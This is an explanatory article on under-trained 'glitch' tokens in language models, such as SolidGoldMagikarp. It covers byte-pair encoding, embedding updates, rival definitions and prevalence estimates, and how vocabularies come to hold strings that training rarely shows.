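# Under-trained tokens and the gaps they expose in training coverage

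## How a language model turns text into tokens and learns from them

An under-trained token is a piece of text that has its own entry in a language model's vocabulary but hardly ever appears in the model's training data. Even a model that can write working software may fail to repeat such a token when asked. The best-known example is the string SolidGoldMagikarp. These tokens show gaps in training coverage more precisely than most model failures do. They arise from how developers build a vocabulary and how each training step changes its entries.

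A language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a symbol or a sequence of bytes (the units in which computers store text). A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can take in or put out. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and passes the model the ID number of each one in order. The model receives only these numbers, so if "cat" is token number 9,246, it receives 9,246 and not the spelling c-a-t. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) notes that before a model sees any data, "its tokenizer has already determined how the data appears".

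GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Beam, a model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 151,936. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair method on ten models with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, which saves computation, but it also contains more tokens that seldom occur.

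### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle a word outside it. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) solved this by adapting byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994 that most tokenizers still use. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text called the tokenizer corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats. The developers choose the number of merges in advance, and the vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting characters.

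Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a corpus of four words: "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. (Their program also adds a marker to the end of each word, omitted here.) The pair e-s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s-t also has a count of 9. The pair w-e has 2 + 6 = 8, from "lower" and "newest", and l-o and o-w have 5 + 2 = 7 each. The program breaks ties by choosing the pair it counted first, so it chooses e-s.

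| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The corpus uses ten different letters, so after four merges the vocabulary has fourteen entries, including "low" and "est". Intermediate tokens also stay in the vocabulary. For example, "es" is still an entry after the second merge, although all nine of its occurrences are now inside "est". Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in their real data, where every "safeguar" had become part of "safeguard".

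The tokenizer splits a new text into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. It turns "lowest", which does not occur in the toy corpus, into the tokens "low" and "est". A given tokenizer always produces the same result for the same text, and this result is called the canonical tokenization. A model could in principle receive other splits of the same word, such as "lo", "w" and "est", but its tokenizer never produces them from ordinary text.

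Many real tokenizers start from bytes instead of letters, so they can represent any text in any script. Some of their tokens are therefore byte sequences that do not form a complete character. Most tokenizers first split the text into chunks, roughly words, and never merge tokens across chunk boundaries. The space before a word usually belongs to its chunk, so "low" at the start of a line and " low" in the middle of a sentence can be separate tokens with separate IDs. Developers also add tokens by hand, such as a marker for the beginning of a text.

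### A vocabulary comes first, and from other text

All of this happens before the model learns anything. Once training starts, each ID has a fixed place in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers rarely change the list of tokens afterwards. Land and Bartolo (2024) observe in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokenizer is typically a separate component trained on a smaller dataset. Some developers reuse a vocabulary that someone else made for another model.

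The smaller dataset is a practical choice because, beyond a certain amount, more text changes a tokenizer's vocabulary very little. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Enough?*, trained 396 tokenizers on between 1 and 900 gigabytes of English text and compared their vocabularies. A BPE tokenizer with 40,960 entries trained on 1 gigabyte shared about 58 percent of its vocabulary with the one trained on all 900. With 150 to 180 gigabytes, it shared more than 90 percent. The entries that still changed were mostly rare ones. They hardly affect the tokenizer's efficiency, since about a fifth of the vocabulary was enough to write over 80 percent of the test text. But they matter for the study of under-trained tokens, because which rare strings receive an entry depends partly on which sample of text the tokenizer's makers used.

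*Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) describes a tokenizer corpus of 175 gigabytes as "very large". Beam learned from 23.8 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 95 terabytes, more than five hundred times the size of that corpus.

Language naturally produces a long tail of rare chunks. In the 175-gigabyte corpus, the most frequent 700,000 of the 58.5 million distinct chunks, or 1.2 percent, made up 99 percent of all occurrences.

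### Two vectors for every token

An ID number is only a label: token 9,246 is in no sense bigger than token 12. The model therefore stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and looks it up when the token occurs in the input. This vector is the token's input embedding. The layers of the network combine the input embeddings of all the tokens so far into a new vector, call it *h*, which sums up what the text up to this point implies about the next token. For the prediction the model needs a second set of vectors, the output embeddings. It multiplies *h* with each token's output embedding to obtain a score, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With vₖ for the output embedding of token *k*, the probability of that token is

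pₖ = exp(vₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · h).

Each vector in Beam has 5,120 numbers, so the input embeddings contain 778 million weights and the output embeddings contain another 778 million.

Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the model. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program measures the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Press and Wolf (2016) showed in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* that these corrections affect the two kinds of embedding very unequally.

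Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "the", "cat", "sat" and "zyx", and training text in which "zyx" never occurs. At one step the input is "the" and the right answer is "cat". Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "the" and "sat" 0.2 each, and "zyx" 0.1. The rule for the output embeddings is simple. The right token's vector moves towards *h* by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and every other token's vector moves away from *h* by an amount proportional to its own p. With η for the size of a training step, the changes are these:

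| Token | Probability | Change in its output embedding | Change in its input embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (the input) | 0.2 | −0.2 η h | changes |
| cat (the right answer) | 0.5 | +0.5 η h | none |
| sat | 0.2 | −0.2 η h | none |
| zyx | 0.1 | −0.1 η h | none |

All four output embeddings change, because all four scores were used to calculate the probabilities. Only one input embedding changes, because the others weren't used to produce *h* and changing them could not have improved the prediction. Press and Wolf derived this for the recurrent networks of the time, considering only the current input word. Nearly all present models are transformers, which base each prediction on the whole passage so far. The input embeddings of all the tokens in that passage can therefore change, but those of absent tokens still do not.

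Over a billion training steps, "zyx" is a wrong answer every time. Each step pushes its output embedding away from *h*, more weakly as its probability falls, and the model learns very thoroughly not to write it. But the model learns nothing about reading "zyx", so if a user types it, the network receives the random vector with which training began, or what is left of it. Other tokens fall on a continuum between this extreme and an everyday word. For example, a token that occurs forty times in the training data has only forty occasions for its input embedding to improve.

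Some models have tied embeddings, which means they use the same vector for a token at input and output. Tying reduces the number of weights, which matters most in small models. In the smallest version of Pythia, a family of open research models, the two embedding tables hold 73 percent of the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models tie their embeddings up to 4 billion weights and keep them separate from 8 billion upwards. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes separate embeddings as the more common choice in models with several billion weights. Beam also has separate embeddings.

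In a tied model, the vector for "zyx" moves at every step, but only as a wrong answer. The imbalance also affects ordinary tokens. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.72 with the untied output embeddings and 0.53 with the untied input embeddings. The two versions were trained on different releases of the data, so tying was not the only difference between them, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. When the researchers amplified the corrections that reach the vectors through the input, the bias toward the output embeddings shrank. This is good evidence for their proposed explanation, that the output side supplies most of the correction early in training.

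Weight decay also shrinks weights by a tiny fraction towards zero at each training step, regardless of the data. At Beam's peak setting, a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 3,800 steps, in a run of about 470,000. Land and Bartolo point out that when developers apply weight decay to untied input embeddings, it is the only thing that changes the vector of a token absent from the input.

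### What each stage of training uses

Developers train a model in stages that use different data and vastly different amounts of it. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text in general. Beam's pretraining data were about 35 percent English web pages, 35 percent computer code, 24 percent scientific and technical material, and 5 percent web pages in all other languages. The data totaled 23.8 trillion tokens because the developers used some sources more than once. Without these repeats, the total was 13.7 trillion.

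A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several steps: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model grades the attempts. Many developers now add a stage before post-training, called mid-training, that uses text chosen to strengthen particular skills.

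The fullest public accounts of training come from models whose makers publish their data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion for training on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for post-training, less than one percent of the pretraining figure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a version of the post-training recipe that has 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, over 300,000 of them from a collection of chatbot conversations, and 150,000 preference pairs.

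Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. For Beam, Reflection AI used direct harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless requests that look harmful, which were included to keep the model from refusing too much. The company trained a separate copy of the model for this purpose and later merged what it had learned into the final one. Even in that copy's training, safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the supervised data and had a weight of 5 percent in the reinforcement learning. If Olmo 3's post-training had the same 1.6 percent, a hypothetical case to show scale, that would be about 700 million safety tokens, or roughly one for every 8,000 tokens of pretraining. Some safety work also happens before post-training. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal data out of Beam's pretraining text, and several groups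 have begun to teach safety earlier, including Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Safety Mid-Training*, also describes most safety training as still happening in post-training.

Pretraining data contains only a small fraction of what a person could type. Beam's vocabulary allows about 3.5 quadrillion different three-token sequences, and 23.8 trillion tokens of text can contain less than 1% of them. For sequences as long as an ordinary question, the share is practically zero. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, and models handle the sensible ones well because they have learned the individual tokens and much about how tokens combine. But a model has no such knowledge of a token that never occurred in training.

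## What counts as an under-trained token

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two researchers at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. Their method searched among the input embeddings, so they wanted to know how these vectors are arranged. They took the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2, GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J share, clustered their embeddings, and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that many clusters contained words with related meanings, but the token nearest to the centre was often unrelated to them. The same few strings recurred near the centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

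Rumbelow and Watkins found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not even repeat them. It turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" into "182". They then tested an instruction-following version of GPT-3 at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token. They tried twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. Some answers were evasive, such as "I can't hear you." Others contained a different word or another of the odd strings. The model also spelled out the wrong letters ("N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline") or produced long, repeating runs of meaningless letters. It replied "You're a jerk." to "StreamerBot". The same prompt could produce different answers on different runs, which should not happen at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal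 scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

To find all such tokens, the researchers asked GPT-3 to repeat every entry in the vocabulary. A program discarded the tokens that GPT-3 repeated correctly, ignoring differences in capitalization and quotation marks, which left a few thousand. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty and ended up with 374 that it could not reproduce. They judged 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused tokens are often parts of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics".

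Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary came from scraped web text while the training corpus was more carefully selected, so the odd tokens rarely appeared in training. SolidGoldMagikarp, for instance, is a Reddit username. OpenAI patched ChatGPT in mid-February 2023, but in June *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) described GPT-4 treating " davidjl", probably part of another Reddit username, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

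*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted the failures of seven models into five types. Answering with an unrelated word, such as "distribute", was one of the rarer types. Unrelated answers made up 9.7 percent of the failures to repeat a token in Text-Davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, and 0.8 percent in GPT-4. The most common failure in GPT-4, at 72 percent, was a string of wrong symbols, a category used only for tokens without any letters, such as a bracket followed by a backslash. In another 24 percent of cases, GPT-4 repeated the question or asked for clarification. Small spelling mistakes accounted for 2 percent of failures in GPT-4 but 27 percent in the smaller Llama 2 7B.

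### Three definitions

The symptoms vary so much that Rumbelow and Watkins never settled on a final list. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), describes "degrees of glitchiness" and the difficulty of drawing a line. Researchers have since drawn it using three different criteria: how often a token occurred in training, the state of its vector, and the model's answers.

In the most literal sense, a token is under-trained if it occurred too rarely in training for the model to learn to handle it. There is no agreed minimum number of occurrences. The relevant count is that of the token itself, which can be much lower than the count of its text. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". When the full name occurs in a text, the tokenizer produces the longer token, so the count of the shorter one doesn't increase. The main practical obstacle is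 that few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom count tokens.

Judged by its weights, a token is under-trained if its vector looks as though training hardly changed it. Anyone can check this in an open model that has suitable vectors for comparison, such as GPT-J. GPT-J's vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, but UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, never uses thirteen of them. All thirteen are among the fifty tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found closest to the average of GPT-J's vectors, at distances of 0.0626 to 0.0640. " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies at 0.0628, so its vector seems to have received about as little training as those of bytes that no valid text contains. Closeness to the average doesn't indicate under-training in every model, though. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, odd strings like this one tend to lie unusually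 far from the average.

By behaviour, a token is faulty if the model fails at a simple task that involves it. The usual name for such a token is "glitch token", which LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), a page on the forum where the first reports appeared, applies to tokens that "cause anomalous output". Li and colleagues made this exact. They asked a model to repeat a token, to spell it with hyphens between the letters, and to give its length in characters. The score of a token *t* is

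C(t) = −(P_repeat + P_spell + P_length),

where each P is 1 if the model gives the expected answer and 0 if it does not. A token is a glitch token if C(t) is at least −2. Since a token that passes all three tasks scores −3, a single failure is enough.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchQuiz, a test that uses the same three tasks with more varied prompts. The highest prevalence figures come from a version in which the model must reproduce the token byte for byte, list its characters in order, and count them correctly. As before, a token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any one of these tasks.

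The three definitions overlap because rare occurrence leaves a token's vector unfinished, and an unfinished vector can lead to wrong answers. They don't always pick out the same tokens, because a model can give a wrong answer for other reasons, and an unfinished vector does no harm if no input uses it.

### Untrained, unreachable, special and partial tokens

A vocabulary also contains entries that resemble under-trained tokens but need separate treatment. Land and Bartolo call tokens "untrained" only if they clearly never occurred in training, and they distinguish three further categories by how the tokenizer handles them.

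| Category | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | It is known never to have occurred in training | The thirteen bytes that UTF-8 never uses |
| Unreachable | The tokenizer never produces it from ordinary text | An entry whose text the tokenizer always splits into other tokens |
| Special | Developers added it by hand as a control marker | The marker for the beginning of a text |
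| Partial-character | It contains an incomplete character | The first of the two bytes that encode "é" |

To check whether a token is unreachable, a program converts the token's ID into text and runs the tokenizer on that text. If the output doesn't contain the original ID, typing the text will not produce the token. If the training text went through the same tokenizer, the token is also untrained. A user can't trigger it by accident, but a program that sends IDs directly to the model still can.

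Partial-character tokens fail the round trip because they do not correspond to any text on their own. For the same reason, nobody can write one into an ordinary request to repeat a string, so Land and Bartolo leave these tokens out of their prompt tests, along with unreachable tokens. Yet a partial-character token may be thoroughly trained. If a vocabulary has no entry for a Chinese character, its tokenizer has to build the character from such tokens every time it occurs.

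Special tokens may be trained heavily or not at all. A marker that opens every document is among the most frequent tokens in training. At the other extreme, GPT-J's developers added 143 dummy tokens only to bring the vocabulary up to a convenient size of 50,400.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

A token's purpose doesn't reliably indicate how much training it received. For example, some older language models learned by filling in blanks, each marked with a special mask token. A model that only predicts the next token has no use for a mask token, but Land and Bartolo point out that one in its vocabulary may still occur in the training data, because web pages about language models mention it. Its vector may therefore have been trained, though for a different use than its designers intended.

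A start-of-text token needs separate counts for its appearances as an input and as a prediction target. It appears in the input at the start of every document, so its input embedding is trained often. But the model never has to predict it, since nothing comes before it. Its output embedding is therefore trained only as a wrong answer, like that of "zyx" in the earlier example. Land and Bartolo list this among the limitations of their method, because a measure based on output embeddings can rank such a token as untrained even though its input embedding is well trained.

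Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model, not just the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed SolidGoldMagikarp as under-trained in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, although all three use GPT-2's vocabulary. The models learned from different data, and GPT-2 has tied embeddings while GPT-J has separate ones, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Tokens that are under-trained in one model are therefore only candidates for testing in another, even if both use the same tokenizer.

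Some glitch tokens look ordinary. Tang and colleagues report one in *GlitchPatch*, "fortawesome", that could pass for a lower-case brand name. With a space in the middle, the text becomes several normal tokens, and the model correctly describes an icon library for web designers. Without the space, it is a single token, and the model describes a game about building forts. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, Text-Davinci-003 answered a question about the game studio Nitrome correctly, but wrote about curry when they deleted one space so that the text contained the token " TheNitrome". These errors are harder to notice than "distribute", because a reader who does not already know the right answer has no reason to suspect them. Both examples establish only a behavioural fault, since neither comes with a count of how often the token occurred in training.

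Some common tokens also fail a test. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", which makes this everyday word a glitch token for that model under Li and colleagues' rule. They also list GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a symptom, although their definition excludes refusals on safety grounds. Such a refusal more likely comes from safety fine-tuning than from missing data.

Li and colleagues also counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. In the largest, GPT-4's glitch tokens made up 2.6 percent of 415 million tokens. Tokens that are rare in training should hardly ever occur in ordinary conversations, so this figure is better evidence that the list contains some very common tokens, which failed a task for reasons other than lack of exposure. The researchers instead take it as evidence that glitch tokens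 are a widespread problem.

### Why the prevalence figures differ

Land and Bartolo usually confirm between 0.1 and 1 percent of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. Rumbelow and Watkins's 374 tokens come to 0.7 percent. Li and colleagues found 7,895 glitch tokens in three vocabularies totaling 182,517 entries, or 4.3 percent. In the GlitchPatch experiments of October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on the three GlitchQuiz tasks. The failure rate ranged from 11.86 percent for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50 percent for Mistral-7B.

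Land and Bartolo normally test only the small part of a vocabulary whose vectors look least trained. To check the effect of this preselection, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo and confirmed 191 as under-trained, or 0.4 percent. Testing only the 993 tokens with the most suspicious vectors had confirmed 175. The preselection missed so few tokens that it can't explain why their figures are so much lower.

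Some tokens count as glitch tokens only because the model miscounts their letters. A token's ID number does not show how many letters it has, so the model has to learn this separately. Tang and colleagues found that an average of 21.6 percent of glitch tokens fail only the counting task, ranging from 15 percent for Llama-3.1-70B to 29 percent for Mistral-7B. These tokens pass the other two tests, so the model can read and write them. Tang and colleagues defend the task by noting that at least 80 to 88 percent of each vocabulary passes it, which suggests to them that the failures are mostly specific to the tokens. That argument is weak because the letters in some strings are harder to count than in others. A model that counts badly will still get short common words right and go wrong on long or unusual ones.

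Even if only failures to repeat a token count, 6.8 to 9.6 percent of each vocabulary fails, which is still around ten times what Land and Bartolo typically find. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how each group defines failure. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model gives it almost no chance of appearing in response to their prompts. Tang and colleagues require an exact match in a single answer. A model that completes "ysics" to "physics" fails their test, although it has plainly recognised the fragment. Vocabularies contain many such word parts, including "rastructure", one of the glitch tokens in the GlitchPatch results. Tang and colleagues also include partial-character tokens, for which the model may have to list single bytes. They did not apply Land and Bartolo's criterion to the same models, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

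Two models with the same tokenizer show how far the result depends on general ability. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same 128,256 tokens, and Meta gives the same size of training corpus for both, about 15 trillion tokens. Yet the smaller model fails on 22,026 tokens and the larger one on 15,878. Tang and colleagues' counts make it possible to split the totals by task:

| Result on the three tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Difference |
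|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat the token | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Repeats it but fails to spell it | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Fails only to count its characters | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |
| All glitch tokens | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% |

Tokens that fail only the counting task account for half of the 6,148-token difference. There is no evidence in the published figures that the larger model has seen these tokens more often. It is better at counting letters, and somewhat better at spelling. Google's Gemma 4 models follow the same pattern. The small E4B model has twice as many counting-only failures as the 31B model (13,135 against 6,485), but only 8 percent more repetition failures. Repetition therefore depends least on a model's ability, which makes it the best of the three tasks for finding under-trained tokens.

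Which tokens fail also depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The two models shared 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of only 34 percent. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also share a vocabulary, the overlap was 65 percent. If lack of exposure were the main cause of the failures, models from the same family with the same vocabulary should fail on mostly the same tokens.

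Land and Bartolo's range of 0.1 to 1 percent is therefore the better estimate of the share of a vocabulary that training has missed. It is probably somewhat low, since it leaves out the tokens they could not test and those that a model handles badly but can still reproduce. The GlitchQuiz figures measure how often a model makes a mistake about a single token for any reason. They are useful to someone whose software has to copy product names or database fields exactly, but they are weak evidence of how much training a token received.

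## Why vocabularies contain strings that training rarely shows

BPE creates a token only for a string that is frequent in the tokenizer corpus, and it measures that frequency just once, before the merge that creates the token. The token can still be rare in training, because the training corpus may contain other text, or the same text in a different form. Later merges may also absorb the string into longer tokens, so that the string stays common but its own token is rarely used. Developers also add some tokens without counting how often they occur.

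### Vocabularies built from other data

The simplest cause is reusing a vocabulary built from different data. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's vocabulary, which OpenAI built from its own collection of web pages. But GPT-J was trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English dataset, and Phi-2 on synthetic text and selected web pages. A Reddit username that was frequent in OpenAI's pages may hardly occur in either model's training data.

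Cleaning the training data can have the same effect, even when the tokenizer isn't reused. Suppose a developer builds the tokenizer from raw text in which one page occurs 5,000 times, then removes duplicates before training the model. The tokenizer counted every string on that page 5,000 times, but the model trains on the page only once. Filters that remove logs, product listings or spam have this effect on whole categories of text.

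Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that something like this caused GPT-2's odd tokens, and many of the sources they later found are text that a filter might well remove. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several usernames to r/counting, a Reddit forum where members post numbers in increasing order. It links "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" to the internal code of an online shop, and ten other tokens to the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program.

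A later LessWrong post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, searches for the strings in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" never occur there, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" occurs once. These counts are consistent with OpenAI having removed the source pages before training, but they don't prove it, because the recreation may lack pages that the original contained. The post expresses doubt that removal explains most glitch tokens.

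An earlier guess, in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, connects "natureconservancy" with a Canadian charity's website and "assetsadobe" with design software. But in OpenWebText, "assetsadobe" is nearly always part of an image address from nature.org, the website of the American Nature Conservancy. The two tokens have the IDs 41380 and 41382, so the tokenizer learned them almost one after the other, and they probably come from the same pages.

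### Repetitive documents

BPE counts how often a string occurs, regardless of where. A string that occurs 100,000 times on one website therefore counts the same as a word that occurs once on each of 100,000 websites. Willison notes that the Reddit user behind the token " davidjl" had made 163,477 posts in r/counting. That could easily be enough for BPE to treat the name like a common word.

Corrupted text can also put such strings in a vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has a family of tokens made of alternating Ã and Â characters, a common result of reading text with the wrong character encoding. BPE merged the pair, then repeatedly merged the result with itself until it produced a token 64 characters long. That token occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always on pages from archive.org, one of which contains about 200,000 characters of the pattern. The token appears often in training data that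 includes these pages, but only surrounded by more of the same pattern, and it may never appear in data that excludes them.

The Chinese spam phrases in one of OpenAI's newer vocabularies probably got there through repetition too, but the cause is easiest to trace in models whose training data is public. For example, Land and Bartolo traced some under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to single documents. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) analyzed one StarCoder2 token, number 48263. It looks like a variable name and consists mainly of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with "ipsum" misspelled as "ipum". Another programmer using the same placeholder would not reproduce the typo, so the token is useless outside its source. BPE built the token step by step, and several of the intermediate pieces also look under-trained.

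The researchers then classified the 2 percent of StarCoder2's vocabulary whose vectors looked least trained. Full or partial names of variables and functions made up 44 percent of these tokens. In two code models with vocabularies three to five times as large, most of the suspicious tokens were instead non-Latin words or characters, at 93 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder and 61 percent in CodeGemma. Both models took their vocabularies from general multilingual models, which is probably why they contain many of these tokens. The researchers selected tokens by their vectors alone, and some of them would pass a prompt test.

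Chizhov and colleagues trained small models of 100 million weights on code, using tokenizers built from a random 0.25 percent of the same files. The first 5,000 merges included tokens from single projects, such as "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR" from one PHP project and "chordie" from a collection of guitar tools. The vectors of these tokens looked under-trained. Because the tokenizer and model learned from the same source, tokenizer reuse and later data cleaning cannot explain this.

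### The same text in a different form

A small change in preprocessing can remove every occurrence of a token from the training corpus. Files written on Windows usually end each line with two characters, a carriage return and a newline, while other systems use only the newline. If the tokenizer corpus contains Windows files, BPE creates tokens that include the carriage return. If a cleaning script then converts all line endings in the training corpus to newlines alone, those tokens never occur in training.

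*Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a model with 120 billion weights, reports that the developers counted how often each of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary occurred in the training corpus and found a large group that never did. The group included tokens for Windows line endings and tab indentation, because earlier processing of the code had removed those byte patterns. It also included tokens for the native digits of Indian scripts. The developers had made sure that the corpus included the right categories of data, but a corpus can contain plenty of code and still lack tabs. After they changed the corpus, it contained the tab and line-ending tokens.

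Land and Bartolo also found under-trained tokens with carriage returns and, in the Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI, tokens that begin with a stray "n", such as "nConsequently". Programmers often write a newline as "\n", so these tokens probably arose when a program dropped the backslash.

Preprocessing differences matter more in practice than most of the odd usernames. Few people will ever type " SolidGoldMagikarp", but anyone who pastes code from a Windows computer may send the model a carriage return.

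### Fragments left behind by merges

A token can also fall out of use although its text is as common in training as it was in the tokenizer corpus. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, use the example of "entucky". BPE joins only two pieces at a time, so it may create "entucky" on the way to "Kentucky". Suppose that "entucky" occurs 1,000 times in the tokenizer corpus, 990 times after a "K" and 10 times in misspellings and broken words. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any fragment:

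| Stage | "entucky" as a separate token | "Kentucky" as a token |
|---|---|---|
| After the merge that creates "entucky" | 1,000 | 0 |
| After the merge of "K" and "entucky" | 10 | 990 |

The letters "entucky" still appear 1,000 times in the text, but 99 percent of those occurrences are now inside a longer token. Like "es" in the toy corpus, "entucky" stays in the vocabulary, with a count of 10. If all 1,000 occurrences had followed a "K", its count would be zero.

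Chizhov and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call "intersection over self". For two tokens x₁ and x₂ that BPE is about to merge, the ratio for x₂ is

IoS(x₂) = f(x₁x₂) / f(x₂),

where f(x₁x₂) is the count of the pair and f(x₂) the count of the token before the merge. For "entucky" it is 990 / 1,000 = 0.99. A value near 1 means that the merge leaves almost nothing behind. Some fragments get there only after several merges. If "ould" occurs 10,000 times, for instance, "would" might take 5,000 of them, "could" 3,000 and "should" 1,900. The ratio is then 0.5 at the first merge, 0.6 at the next and 0.95 at the last, and 100 occurrences remain.

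The OpenWebText counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* include real cases. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had classed " practition" as a probable mystery because it is not an English word and no single website seemed to be its source. The presence of " practitioner" and " practitioners" in GPT-2's vocabulary explains it.

| Fragment | Its own count | A longer token that contains it | Count of the longer token |
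|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioners" | 14,646 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "Fortunately" | 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteers" | 20,284 |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behavior" | 20,609 |
| " TheNitrome" | 0 | " TheNitromeFan" | 0 |

Including the 9,942 occurrences of " practitioner", the fragment " practition" is a separate token in only about one of every 1,900 cases. In GPT-2, "ortunately" behaved as a glitch token but " volunte" behaved normally, which suggests that a few dozen examples can be enough for a model of that kind. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from a handful of tokens and a recreated corpus. The last row combines two causes, because the longer name absorbed the shorter one and then disappeared too.

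The 13 leftover cases of " practition" are mostly misspellings, words broken across lines and rare forms such as "practitioning". A typo can produce the fragment because the tokenizer applies merges in the order it learned them. GPT-2's tokenizer learned "err" long before " practitioner", so in the misspelling " practitionerr" it joins the last three letters first, which leaves " practition" by itself.

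Token IDs often reveal fragments, because in GPT-2 they follow the order of the merges. If nearly every "entucky" follows a "K", the pair "K" and "entucky" is almost as frequent as the pair just merged to form "entucky", so the program merges it very soon afterward. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have the consecutive IDs 42089 and 42090. " practition" has the ID 17629, but " practitioners" has 24068 and " practitioner" has 32110, because the two words split its occurrences between them, which made each less frequent and delayed its merge.

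*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Chinese. The vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models contains a four-character idiom meaning "confusing", and the entry immediately before it is the idiom's first three characters, which mean nothing on their own.

### How common fragments are

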